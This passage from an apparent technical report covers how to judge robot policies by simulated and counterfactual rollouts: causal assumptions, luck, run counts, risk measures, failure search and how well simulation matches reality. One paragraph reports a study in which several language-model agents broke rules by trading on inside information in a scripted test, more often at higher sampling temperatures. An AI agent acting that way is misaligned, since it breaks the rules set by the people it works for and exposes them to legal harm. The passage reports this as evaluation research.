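Buesing and colleagues tested how much this matters on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. At each step, every square of the ten-by-ten grid had a 90% chance of looking empty, whatever it held. The researchers estimated the scores of three policies, from nearly perfect to nearly random. When they ran fresh rollouts from starting positions drawn from a learned model, the puzzles were often unsolvable and the estimates were far off. When they inferred the starting positions from complete records of 50 steps, the estimates were accurate, and the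 error shrank as the records grew longer. The records came from a player that moved at random, not from the policies being evaluated.

For the hospital, this is a reason to take situations from the logs of many ordinary passages rather than invent a crowd of simulated visitors. But the test was easier than an accident investigation, because the researchers used the true rules of the game and trained the inference model with access to the hidden positions. They warn that poor inference could lead to blaming the agent's actions for a bad outcome that the environment caused. For instance, an investigator who wrongly infers that the visitor walked out slowly will conclude that the robot had time to stop.

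### Several causal models, one set of probabilities

Suppose the hospital asks whether B's robot would have hit the visitor that A's robot hit. Knowing both hit rates exactly isn't enough to answer this. Let w be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 for each person behind the corner. In one causal model, w measures how alert the person is. A's robot hits people who score below 2, and B's robot hits people who score below 40, so B's robot would have hit anyone that A's robot hit.

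In another model, B still hits people who score below 40, but A hits people who score above 98. These might be visitors who walk in front of a slow robot because it looks harmless, but would have jumped back from a fast one. The hit rates are again 2% and 40%, but now B would certainly have missed A's victim. No experiment on hit rates can distinguish the two models, because nobody can send both robots past the same visitor at the same moment.

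The reverse question, whether A's robot would have hit someone B's robot hit, has a much firmer answer. A hits only 2 people in 100 and B hits 40, so at least 38 of the 40 people B hits, or 95%, would have escaped injury under A, whichever causal model is right. This question is more useful for assigning fault. Oberst and Sontag point out that a medical malpractice claim has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care.

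Their example has four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the action taken, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the alternative. A computer can sample from either list by laying the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and drawing a random point. If outcome 2 occurred and the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same point gives outcome 3 under the alternative action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4 instead, even though both orders reproduce the probabilities exactly.

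The first answer looks odd because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. The observed outcome can change to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. They satisfy the condition with the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. The evaluator keeps the random numbers and changes the probabilities. With only two outcomes, hit or miss, the condition implies that B would have hit A's victim. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot confirm this assumption.

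Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all the causal models that fit. In their small example, some of these ranges run from 0 to 1, as the range for A's victim does. They object to the Gumbel-max model because it can make an outcome more likely after the evaluator learns that it could have happened and didn't. In the example, it raises one such probability from 60% to 65%. Ruling this out and requiring stability narrows the widest ranges in the example to single values, but that is a further assumption. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for error in the probabilities themselves, which for a robot usually come from limited data.

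A detailed simulator reduces the problem. If it calculates a collision from the visitor's position and walking speed, physics determines much of what would have happened under B. But the programmer must still assume how a visitor who strolled in front of a slow robot would react to a fast one, and could easily do so without noticing. An evaluator who only compares harm rates can ignore the problem, because every model that fits gives a rate of 2% for A and 40% for B when someone is there.

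### A model with something missing

Errors in the probabilities are more dangerous because they distort both fresh and counterfactual rollouts. Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this with simulated patients who have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They treated 1,000 patients using a nearly ideal doctor's policy, scoring 1 for each discharge and −1 for each death. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, learned a model from the remaining data, and trained a new treatment policy on that model.

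Over 100 repetitions, the doctor's policy averaged 0.31. The learned model predicted that the new policy would average 0.81, but the new policy actually averaged −0.27. Counterfactual rollouts, which started from the individual patients' records, gave similarly inflated estimates.

The counterfactual rollouts did help to find the mistake. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. A doctor could check those charts. In one of them, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no information about glucose, and it had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when their other three vital signs are normal. At the hospital, an engineer could check each real injury that B avoids in simulation for something the simulator leaves out, such as a wet floor.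 Fresh rollouts don't allow this check because they have no real case to compare with.

### Redrawing what other people do

*Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Hart and Knoll, 2020) keeps the scene fixed and varies the behaviour of the other road users. The policy controls a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway. Before the policy may act, the system copies the current scene several times. In each copy, one nearby vehicle brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, without reacting to anything around it. The system runs each copy forward by one second and averages the collision rate across the copies. If the average is above a chosen limit, a conventional driving program takes over.

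After training, the learned policy on its own reached its goal 32% of the time and crashed 48% of the time. With a limit of zero, the system let the policy drive 76% of the time, and the car reached its goal in 99.8% of episodes without a collision. These results are from simulation, with 250 episodes for each limit.

The method is only loosely counterfactual, because it works forward from the present and uses no inference from a finished episode. It also gives braking, steady driving and acceleration equal weight, however often real drivers do each. This makes no difference when the limit is zero, because a single collision in any copy stops the policy. But the average doesn't predict actual harm. If a hospital set the limit at zero and varied the visitor's movements enough, it would reject both A and B, since each hits some of the people who step out.

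When the rollouts start also matters, as it did for the policy that plans its routes around the corner. If they start one second before B's robot reaches the visitor, B's worst decision, which was not to slow down, is already part of the starting situation, and A might do no better from there. The starting time matters for the same reason in the dispute over a robotaxi's approach speed in Santa Monica.

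### A third policy reverses the ranking

A has been safer than B so far, whichever facts the evaluator kept. Now suppose the manufacturer offers policy C, which takes a different route and injures someone on 0.5% of its trips, whether or not anyone is behind the blind corner. If the evaluator starts from A's accident and keeps the visitor in place, A injures someone in 2% of rollouts and C in 0.5%, so C looks four times as safe. Over all passages, A's rate is 0.1% and C's is still 0.5%, so A is five times as safe.

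Both comparisons are correct. A's harm rate is 2% multiplied by the share of passages in which somebody is behind the corner, so A and C are equally safe when that share is 25%. B and C are equally safe when the share is 1.25%. The table's shares for the night shift and visiting hours are invented for illustration.

| Someone is behind the corner in | A | B | C | Safest to most dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
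| 1% of passages (night shift) | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.5% | A, B, C |
| 5% of passages (all hours) | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | A, C, B |
| 30% of passages (visiting hours) | 0.6% | 12% | 0.5% | C, A, B |
| Every passage (visitor kept in place) | 2% | 40% | 0.5% | C, A, B |

A always ranks above B, because both take the same route and A is twenty times as safe whenever someone is there. The evaluator needs the situation distribution only to rank C. Reporting the 25% threshold along with any verdict would be sensible, since the hospital can check who is in its corridors more easily than it can check a simulator.

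After an accident, people will picture the visitor standing there, which makes C look better. If a hospital switched from A to C for this reason, injuries would rise from about 10 to about 50 per ten thousand trips.

### How wide should the set of situations be?

A's accident happened during a delivery robot's passage, and perhaps also during visiting hours, on a wet floor, and with a heavy load. Each description puts it in a different class of passages with a different harm rate, and nothing about the accident determines which class is right. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Adding detail doesn't solve it, because the most detailed class contains only the passage where the accident happened, so its harm rate is 100%.

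Peels's answer to a similar problem was to consider only nearby possible worlds. Carter and Peterson, in *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited*, argue that any account of luck limited to the nearest worlds is mistaken. They imagine someone who takes the train from Edinburgh to London to meet their sister. The train usually runs at least ten minutes late, but today it arrives on time at 7.59 p.m., which only just counts as lucky. Arriving in London by 7.59 p.m. by any means is a different event, and it isn't a matter of luck, because in slightly more distant worlds the traveller notices the delay at Peterborough and changes to a reliable coach. An account that looks only at the nearest worlds has to treat the two events alike.

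They also discuss a case by Jennifer Lackey, in which Sophie buries her treasure in the only spot on an island where roses will grow. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing about the treasure, digs there to plant a rose bush. He finds the treasure in all the nearest possible worlds, yet finding it seems lucky. An evaluator who only shifts the visitor's movements by half a second could miss a coincidence in the same way. If the robot hits the visitor in every rollout, the accident looks inevitable, although they met at the corner by chance.

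Carter and Peterson's remedy is to count all possible worlds but give distant ones less weight. At each distance x from the actual world, d(x) is the share of worlds in which the event happens, and w(x) is a weight that falls as x grows. The event's luck score is the sum of w(x) × (1 − d(x)) over all distances, and a higher score means more luck.

For example, if rollouts that keep the visitor in place get weight 1 and rollouts that redraw everything get weight 0.5, an injury by A scores 0.98 + 0.4995, or about 1.48 out of a possible 1.5. An injury by B scores 0.60 + 0.49, or 1.09. The score separates the two policies, which Peels's yes-or-no definition could not do. But Carter and Peterson don't specify how fast the weights should fall, and the weights here are arbitrary.

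Their weights also measure how similar a situation is to the actual one, whereas forecasting harm requires knowing how often the situation occurs. A corridor with the visitor half a metre further back is much more similar to the one in the accident than an empty corridor is, but the robot will meet the empty corridor far more often. The hospital should therefore weight situations by how often it expects them. If it is choosing one policy for all hours, it should include all passages. If it can switch policies during the day, it could run A most of the time and C during visiting hours. A manufacturer that sells to a hundred hospitals needs a wider set of situations than any one of them.

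Even when the set is tied to a decision, the parties can still argue about what belongs in it, and they will have reasons to. A's manufacturer would prefer to count every passage, and C's only those with somebody behind the corner. The best protection is probably to fix the situation distribution before anyone sees the results and before any accident happens.

### Is a policy's own randomness luck?

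Some of the variation between rollouts comes from the robot itself. Many recent policies generate each movement from a set of random numbers. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) explains that with the now-standard sampling method, these initial numbers are the policy's only source of randomness. The researchers tried 300 fixed sets of numbers on a task where a robot must get past three levels of obstacles. Different sets sent the robot along different routes, so a developer could choose the route by choosing the numbers.

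Suppose B's software draws new random numbers on every passage, and on the day of the accident an unlucky draw makes the robot brake late. The evaluator should redraw the numbers in each rollout, exactly as the robot does in service, and count all the results. The particular draw was luck, but the developers chose a policy that draws at random and so sometimes brakes late, and the evaluator is judging that policy. Similarly, a driver who tosses a coin to decide whether to slow down at a corner is reckless however the coin lands. Buesing and colleagues' proof allows the redrawing even if the evaluator holds the visitor and everything else about the scene fixed.

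If the manufacturer instead draws the numbers once and stores them in the robot, an unlucky draw makes the robot brake late every time it meets the same situation. Braking late is then a disposition of the robot, so the draw counts as constitutive luck, and the rollouts should keep the stored numbers fixed.

The amount of randomness is also part of the policy. *LoRN* (2026) reports that four trained robot policies all failed when the scale of their random input was changed far enough from normal, with everything else held fixed. Hart and Knoll's car sampled its actions at random during training but used the average action afterwards, so an evaluator who tested it with random actions would have been judging a different policy.

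The clearest figures on conduct come from language models. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put seven models in a scripted scenario that tempts an AI agent to trade on inside information. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words, and ran each model 300 times at each setting. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to about 30%. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed at about zero at every temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the rules in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures.

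Libert and colleagues studied one scripted decision about a trade, which is very different from a robot braking at a corner. Their result still shows that the same trained network can behave acceptably at one sampling setting and badly at another. A verdict on "policy B" therefore has to specify the sampling settings as well as the network, and changing those settings after the evaluation creates an untested policy.

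Setting the temperature to 0 should in principle remove the randomness, but the violation rates still varied by 3 to 10 points between repeated sets of 300 runs. DeepSeek's 5.3% violation rate also suggests that some randomness remained, because a fully deterministic agent that faced the same script 300 times would break the rules either every time or never. Turning off the sampling may therefore not be enough to replay a robot's accident exactly. The robot's log also needs to include the random numbers it drew and, ideally, the actions it computed, so that an investigator can see where a replay departs from the original.

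## How many runs are needed and how to score them

Judging a policy by its actual outcome takes only one run, which has already happened. Estimating the distribution of possible outcomes takes many simulated runs, and someone has to pay for the computing and review the results. The number of runs needed depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

### The price of a clean record

Suppose a policy injures someone in a share p of its passages. If the rollouts are independent, the probability that n of them in a row end without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below p, the evaluator needs a clean record so long that a policy with a rate of p would produce it at most 5% of the time:

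(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p. Runs with no harm only give an upper bound on the harm rate, and measuring the rate itself takes far more runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that plain random sampling needs about 10ʳ⁺² runs to measure a probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10%.

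| Harm rate | Harm-free runs to claim a lower rate | Runs to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | About 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 100,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 100 million |

Wu and colleagues reached 0.8 seconds per episode. At that speed, 2,995 runs take 40 minutes and three million take about four weeks. Computing time varies with the simulator, and *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor for repeating one benchmark with eight policies.

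Requiring a clean record makes the test hard to pass. Policy A, whose injury rate is exactly 0.1%, would complete 2,995 runs without an injury only 5% of the time. A policy needs a rate of about one in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. A manufacturer might therefore be tempted to restart the count after each injury. Policy A would then need about 19,000 runs, on average, to complete 2,995 in a row without an injury, and that record would not be evidence that its rate is below 0.1%. The evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance and count every injury, or use a method designed for stopping early.

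Robotics researchers usually run far fewer trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute chose 50 runs per task on hardware and 200 in simulation, without deriving either number. Such counts may be enough to measure how often a robot completes a task, but policy B would get through 50 passages without an injury 36% of the time. Even 200 harm-free runs support only the claim that the rate of harm is below 1.5%.

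The formula also requires the runs to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared setups and operators can make robot trials correlated. In simulation, correlation is more likely to come from reused data. If the evaluator builds 2,995 rollouts from the recorded paths of 20 visitors, the robot has still been tested on only 20 visitors' paths, and someone who walks differently from all of them could expose a fault that the rollouts missed.

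### Ranking two policies

Ranking two policies can take far fewer runs than certifying one. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same standard formula gives roughly 450 runs each for A and B, though it is only approximate when injuries are this rare. Telling a 0.1% injury rate from a 0.2% one would take about 23,500 runs per policy.

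Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, reduce the number with a test that can stop early. The evaluator runs the two policies in pairs and scores each run between 0 and 1. A running total starts at 1, and after each pair the evaluator multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the total doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore stop when it gets there and declare the new policy better. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer runs than fixed batches. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) had already introduced an efficient early-stopping test for scores of success or failure, and Snyder and colleagues needed up to 50%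 fewer runs than such tests by allowing partial credit.

For the delivery robots, partial credit could mean scoring how close each one comes to the visitor. Near misses are more common than injuries, so the evaluator would need fewer runs. But this works only if near misses are a good guide to injuries. A policy that passed everyone at 20 centimetres under perfect control would score badly even though it hurt nobody.

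### Averages and tails

If the evaluator records severity as well, the outcome distribution contains thousands of different costs, and a verdict usually reduces them to one number. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, work with four ways of doing this:

- **Mean cost** is the average over all runs.
- **Failure probability** is the share of runs that end in failure. It equals the mean cost if every failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0.
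- **Value-at-risk** at level τ is the smallest cost that at least a share τ of the runs do not exceed.
- **Conditional value-at-risk** at level τ is the average cost of the worst 1 − τ of the runs.

Suppose that in 1,000 runs, one policy causes a single injury of severity 10, and another causes ten scrapes of severity 1, each in a different run.

| Measure | One serious injury | Ten scrapes | Which looks safer |
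|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.01 | 0.01 | Equal |
| Failure probability | 0.1% | 1% | One serious injury |
| Value-at-risk, 99.9% | 0 | 1 | One serious injury |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 99.9% | 10 | 1 | Ten scrapes |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 99% | 1 | 1 | Equal |

Every row is calculated from the same runs, so running more simulations cannot settle which row to use. A hospital that wants to hurt as few people as possible will look at the failure probability. A hospital that thinks no number of scrapes is as bad as a broken hip will look at the worst 0.1% of runs, where the two policies differ tenfold. Even the tie in mean cost depends on the moral assumption that a serious injury is exactly ten times as bad as a scrape.

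Value-at-risk is a poor choice on its own because it doesn't reflect how bad outcomes get beyond the chosen level. It would still be 0 for the first policy if the injury were a death. Conditional value-at-risk gives rare disasters extra weight. People do something similar when they react to an actual accident, but this measure applies the extra weight to every policy, including those whose disaster hasn't happened yet. As with the situation distribution, the hospital should choose its measure before anyone sees the results.

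### What a finite number of runs can guarantee

Vincent and colleagues use n runs to calculate an upper bound on each of these measures. The bound is at or above the policy's true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where the evaluator chooses the error rate δ. This holds however complicated the robot is. For the failure probability, the bound is the highest rate at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have a probability of at least δ. With no failures and δ = 0.05, this is the clean-record formula again. Ten injuries in 10,000 runs would put A's harm rate below about 0.17%, and 200 would put B's below about 2.2%.

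Value-at-risk at the 99.9% level also needs at least 2,995 runs. Conditional value-at-risk at the same level needs about 1.5 million, because with fewer runs the paper's formula returns only the largest possible loss. The evaluator must state that largest loss in advance, both for this formula and for the paper's bound on the mean, because otherwise a catastrophe too rare to appear in the sample could raise the true value without limit. The hospital would therefore have to decide, before the first run, how much worse a death is than a bruise.

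Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots, using 100 runs for each bound, an error rate of 20%, and τ = 0.7. They recalculated every bound 1,000 times from fresh runs and compared it with a value from 10,000 runs. The bounds held at least 80% of the time, as the theory requires. The bounds on failure probability and value-at-risk were close to the true values, but those on the mean and conditional value-at-risk were rather loose. A hospital would want stricter settings, which use the same mathematics but need more runs.

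Their main example is a simulated robot hand that has to flip an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each of 20 candidate policies 30 times and picked the one with the lowest bound on its value-at-risk. Over 500 repetitions, the winning policy's bound held less than the promised 80% of the time, because the winner had often benefited from resultant luck in its 30 runs.

The remedy is to make the bound for each of the m policies stricter, with an error rate of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). With this correction, the winner's bound met the 80% target. If a hospital chose among 20 policies and wanted 95% confidence that the winner's failure rate was at most 0.1%, a policy would need about 5,965 runs without a failure, instead of 2,995.

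All these guarantees assume that the simulator reproduces the real probabilities exactly and that the runs are independent. Vincent and colleagues accept that neither assumption will be quite true in practice. They use a number, α, to describe the mismatch between simulation and reality. For injuries, α is the most that the simulator could understate the real harm rate. If a policy's real harm rate is 0.1% but its simulated rate is 0.05%, it has a 22% chance of producing 2,995 harm-free runs and wrongly passing the test, instead of the intended 5%.

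The evaluator can restore the guarantee by adding α to the bound. When Vincent and colleagues gave a walking robot noisier starting positions than the simulator had assumed, the adjusted bounds held at the stated confidence level as long as the shift stayed within α. But if the simulator might understate injuries by one percentage point, no number of runs can support a claim that the injury rate is below 1%. The calculation also needs a value for α, which Vincent and colleagues concede may be hard to specify.

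### Looking for accidents on purpose

When harm is very rare, most random runs contain no failures, so engineers also search for failures directly. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in ahead, and random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 random runs, which took more than 26 hours, the truck never crashed.

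They then searched for failures in two ways. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose the noise. The program's reward is higher when it causes a collision and when the noise is likely to occur. The truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs with noise chosen this way. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a model to generate noise patterns, keeps the most dangerous 30%, retrains the model on those, and repeats. It caused collisions in about 3% of 300 runs, but the noise was much more likely to occur and the collisions were more varied.

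Both percentages are failure rates within a search, not crash rates on the road. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses "failure rate" for the share of generated simulations that end in a collision, which measures how efficiently the search uses computing. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) also distinguishes the failure probability under a search from the true one. For A, a search that always puts somebody behind the corner has a "failure rate" of 2% instead of 0.1%, so it finds an injury after about 50 runs instead of 1,000. If the search also learns when the visitor should step out, its "failure rate" could approach 100% without any change in the policy.

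Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by the situation's real probability divided by its probability in the search. Suppose the evaluator places somebody behind the corner in half of 10,000 runs instead of the real 5%. Each run with somebody there gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. A injures about 100 people, which count as 10, so the estimated injury rate is 10/10,000, the correct 0.1%. Plain sampling would produce only about 10 injuries in 10,000 runs, so its typical error would be about 32%, compared with about 10% here. It would need 100,000 runs to do as well.

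*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can fail when the search doesn't cover the region where failures occur. If A also hits people while reversing out of the loading bay, an evaluator who samples only the corner will never find out, however carefully they weight the results. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by drawing a fixed share of runs from the ordinary distribution, which also keeps any single run from getting an enormous weight.

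The savings vary. In a simple simulation of a car braking behind another, Dietrich and colleagues' bound approached the true failure rate much faster than plain counting did. The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor because their search had located its failures less accurately. There, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, against 1.43% from plain counting and a true rate of about 1.37%.

A failure found by search is still useful without a weight, because an engineer can examine what caused it. The diffusion method found nine crashes. Warner and colleagues attribute five to the planner and class the other four as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, a distinction that matters for judging the policy. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating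 the probability of failure as separate objectives. A lawyer who shows a jury A's robot hitting simulated visitors in run after run has shown that failures can be found, but not which failure is most likely or how probable failure is.

### Who watches the runs?

If a person spends 20 seconds on each clip, 2,995 runs take about 16.6 hours to watch. Three million take about 16,600 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore have to watch a sample, group similar runs, or score the runs with software.

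A random sample of clips can easily miss rare harm. A injures about three people in 2,995 runs, and a reviewer who watches a random tenth of the clips will miss all three about 73% of the time. A reviewer could use the time better by grouping similar runs and watching a few clips from each group. Warner and colleagues sorted 300 of the truck's crashes into three groups by the pattern of sensor noise, and replaying each group's typical pattern caused crashes again. But runs with similar noise may still differ in morally important ways, such as whether the robot had time to stop.

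Software can score physical harm well if the simulator tracks contact. *RoboScape* (2025) notes that a conventional simulator reports directly whether a run succeeded, whereas somebody has to judge the videos that a learned world model generates. *SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic safety labels with human ones on 240 simulated runs of robot arms. The software flagged 98.77% of the runs that people called unsafe, and people agreed with 95.81% of its alarms.

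Those percentages correspond to 160 correct alarms, 2 misses and 7 false alarms among 78 safe runs. Most runs in the test were unsafe, unlike those in a hospital corridor. At the same 9% false-alarm rate, software checking A's 2,995 runs would flag about 270 harmless ones along with the three injuries. A person could review the flagged runs in an hour and a half, 15 hours less than reviewing every run. Checking for missed injuries is harder, because a reviewer who watches 300 unflagged clips and finds no injury can conclude only that fewer than 1% of the unflagged clips contain one. That limit is ten times A's harm rate.

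Software is worse at scoring runs when the harm isn't physical. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested whether AI models that interpret images could read people's behaviour towards a robot. The models described the behaviour correctly in 65 of 108 clips where the interpretation depended on where people were looking. Some clips had more than one reasonable interpretation, since a fixed gaze can mean welcome or curiosity. A robot that frightens patients without touching them could easily get a perfect automatic score.

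Automatic scoring also requires people to settle moral questions before they see any runs. Someone decides whether brushing against a walking frame counts as harm, and the software applies that decision thousands of times. The reviewers in *SafeStage* received a written safety requirement for each task, so their agreement with the software shows that it can apply a rule, but not whether the rule is good. *EAST* (2026), which tests robots by injecting faults into simulations, explicitly leaves concepts that need normative judgment outside its automatic checks. A hospital could have nurses and patients rate a few dozen varied clips, without knowing which policy produced them, and write the scoring rule from their ratings. People would then make the moral judgment once, on a manageable number of clips, but they would also need to look at any later run that the rule doesn't cover.

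### When the expense is worth it

The value of more runs depends on what decision they could change. About 450 runs of each policy are enough to tell A from B, and one person can watch all 900 clips in five hours. Replacing B with A prevents 19 injuries in every thousand passages, so the hospital should do the comparison. If it has already withdrawn a policy after a minor scrape and doesn't plan to bring it back, thousands of runs would change very little.

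Testing for rarer harms should be the manufacturer's job. Telling a harm rate of one in a million from two in a million takes about 23.5 million plain random runs for each policy. Choosing the better policy would prevent one injury a decade at a hospital whose robots make 100,000 passages a year, but about 100 injuries a year for a manufacturer whose robots make 100 million. The manufacturer also needs to run the evaluation only once, because every robot uses the same policy file.

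The car industry has faced this problem for longer. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the international standard ISO 21448, manufacturers are asked to set an acceptable level for the risk that remains after all safety measures. In the standard's example, automatic braking may brake by mistake no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. It can take an impractical amount of test driving to show that a highly automated car meets such a level. The paper reviews ways to reduce that amount and finds that all of them have gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none can fully replace road tests.

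For a hospital, the simulator's accuracy limits how many runs are worth doing. If the simulator could understate the harm rate by 0.1 percentage points, 30,000 harm-free runs support a claim that the real rate is at most about 0.11%, and three million lower that limit only to 0.1001%. The money for those extra runs is better spent on comparing the simulator with real robots.

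## Experiments comparing simulated with real robot outcomes

Ten thousand rollouts of policy A are useful to the hospital only if A's robot would behave much the same way in a real corridor. Researchers have tested this by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots, mostly robot arms that move objects on a table. The simulations usually ranked the policies correctly, but they predicted each policy's success rate less reliably. A correct ranking is enough to choose between A and B, but the hospital needs an accurate success rate to decide whether A is safe enough to keep.

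### Three kinds of simulator

A physics engine calculates how objects move and collide from their shapes, masses and friction. Researchers have to supply a 3D model of every object and make the simulated camera images realistic enough for the policy to work. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* recreated a robot arm and its table in a physics engine and adjusted the lighting until the policies performed as well as possible.

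A second kind of simulator rebuilds a real scene from images. In Gaussian splatting, software represents the scene as a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent patches and adjusts them until pictures of the cloud match the camera's. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) film a scene for two to five minutes, turn the film into patches and solid surfaces, and use a physics engine to move the robot and the objects. A new scene usually takes less than 20 minutes of human work and less than an hour in total. A hospital could film the blind corner on the day of an accident, before anyone moves the furniture.

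The third kind is a learned video model. It takes the current image and the robot's next movements and predicts the images that follow, which the policy then uses to choose its next movements. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained theirs on about 600 recorded episodes per task, which took one person about six hours to collect. Nobody has to model the objects, but the video model doesn't enforce physical laws, so objects can appear or vanish. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a Google DeepMind study, show a video in which an object appears while the gripper handles a different one. If a visitor appeared or disappeared this way, the simulation could show an injury that wouldn't really happen or miss one that would.

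### Two measures of agreement

Most of these studies use Pearson correlation. If R is a policy's average score on real robots and S its average score in simulation, then

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

where the sums run over the policies and the bars mark averages. The result is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 if they have no linear relationship.

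The other common measure, mean maximum rank violation, shows how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, the evaluator finds the policies that the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any of them. The measure is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 means a perfect ranking.

Suppose three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 60% of the time on real robots, and 20%, 45% and 40% of the time in simulation. The simulation ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 percentage points. The rank violation is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07, and the correlation is about 0.87.

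Jain and colleagues treat a high correlation and a low rank violation as signs of a well-calibrated simulation, but a simulator that halves every rate would get a perfect result on both measures. If the true injury rates were 0.1% for A and 2% for B, it would give 0.05% and 1%, and the hospital would think A twice as safe as it is.

Rank violation is also a poor guide when harm is rare. If a simulator reversed the ranking of A and B, its rank violation would be only 0.019, because the two injury rates differ by 1.9 percentage points. Choromanski and colleagues report 0.06 for one of their comparisons and reasonably count it as a good result, since their policies' success rates differ by much more. An evaluator comparing injury rates would do better to look at the ranking itself or the ratio between the rates.

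### How well simulation ranks policies

The main comparisons differ in their simulators and in how much real testing stands behind them.

| Study | Simulator | Policies | Real runs | Agreement with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Scene rebuilt from film | Several general-purpose policies | 20 per policy in each of six scenes | Average r of 0.9, lowest 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | Learned video model | Four types, including half-trained versions | 20 per version on each of four tasks | Strong correlation on every task |
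| *RoboWorld* | Learned video model | Eight | An existing public leaderboard | r of 0.989 |
| Choromanski and colleagues | Learned video model | Eight versions of one policy | More than 1,600 in all | Strong correlation |

Jain and colleagues ran each policy 50 times in simulation on each task, such as stacking blocks or putting tape in a container. Their result of 0.81 for the worst scene is more useful to a hospital than the average of 0.9, because the hospital cares about one particular corridor. The results from real robots are also uncertain. If a policy succeeds half the time and the evaluator scores each run as a success or a failure, 20 runs give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Jain and colleagues gave partial credit for each stage of a task, which reduces the error somewhat.

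On Libero, an older simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although on real robots they ranged from poor to good. The policies are hard to tell apart on such an easy test, and running it more times would only measure their similar scores more precisely.

Realistic scenes alone were not enough, so the researchers mixed real and simulated parts to find out why. When one policy received real camera images but the physics engine determined how the arm moved, it performed as well as before. When it received simulated images and moved the real arm, its performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. If the same holds for delivery robots, how a simulated visitor looks to the robot's cameras could matter more than how the wheels grip the floor.

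Jain and colleagues dealt with this by briefly retraining every policy on a mixture of its original data and about 350 demonstrations recorded in other simulated scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and too much retraining lowered it again.

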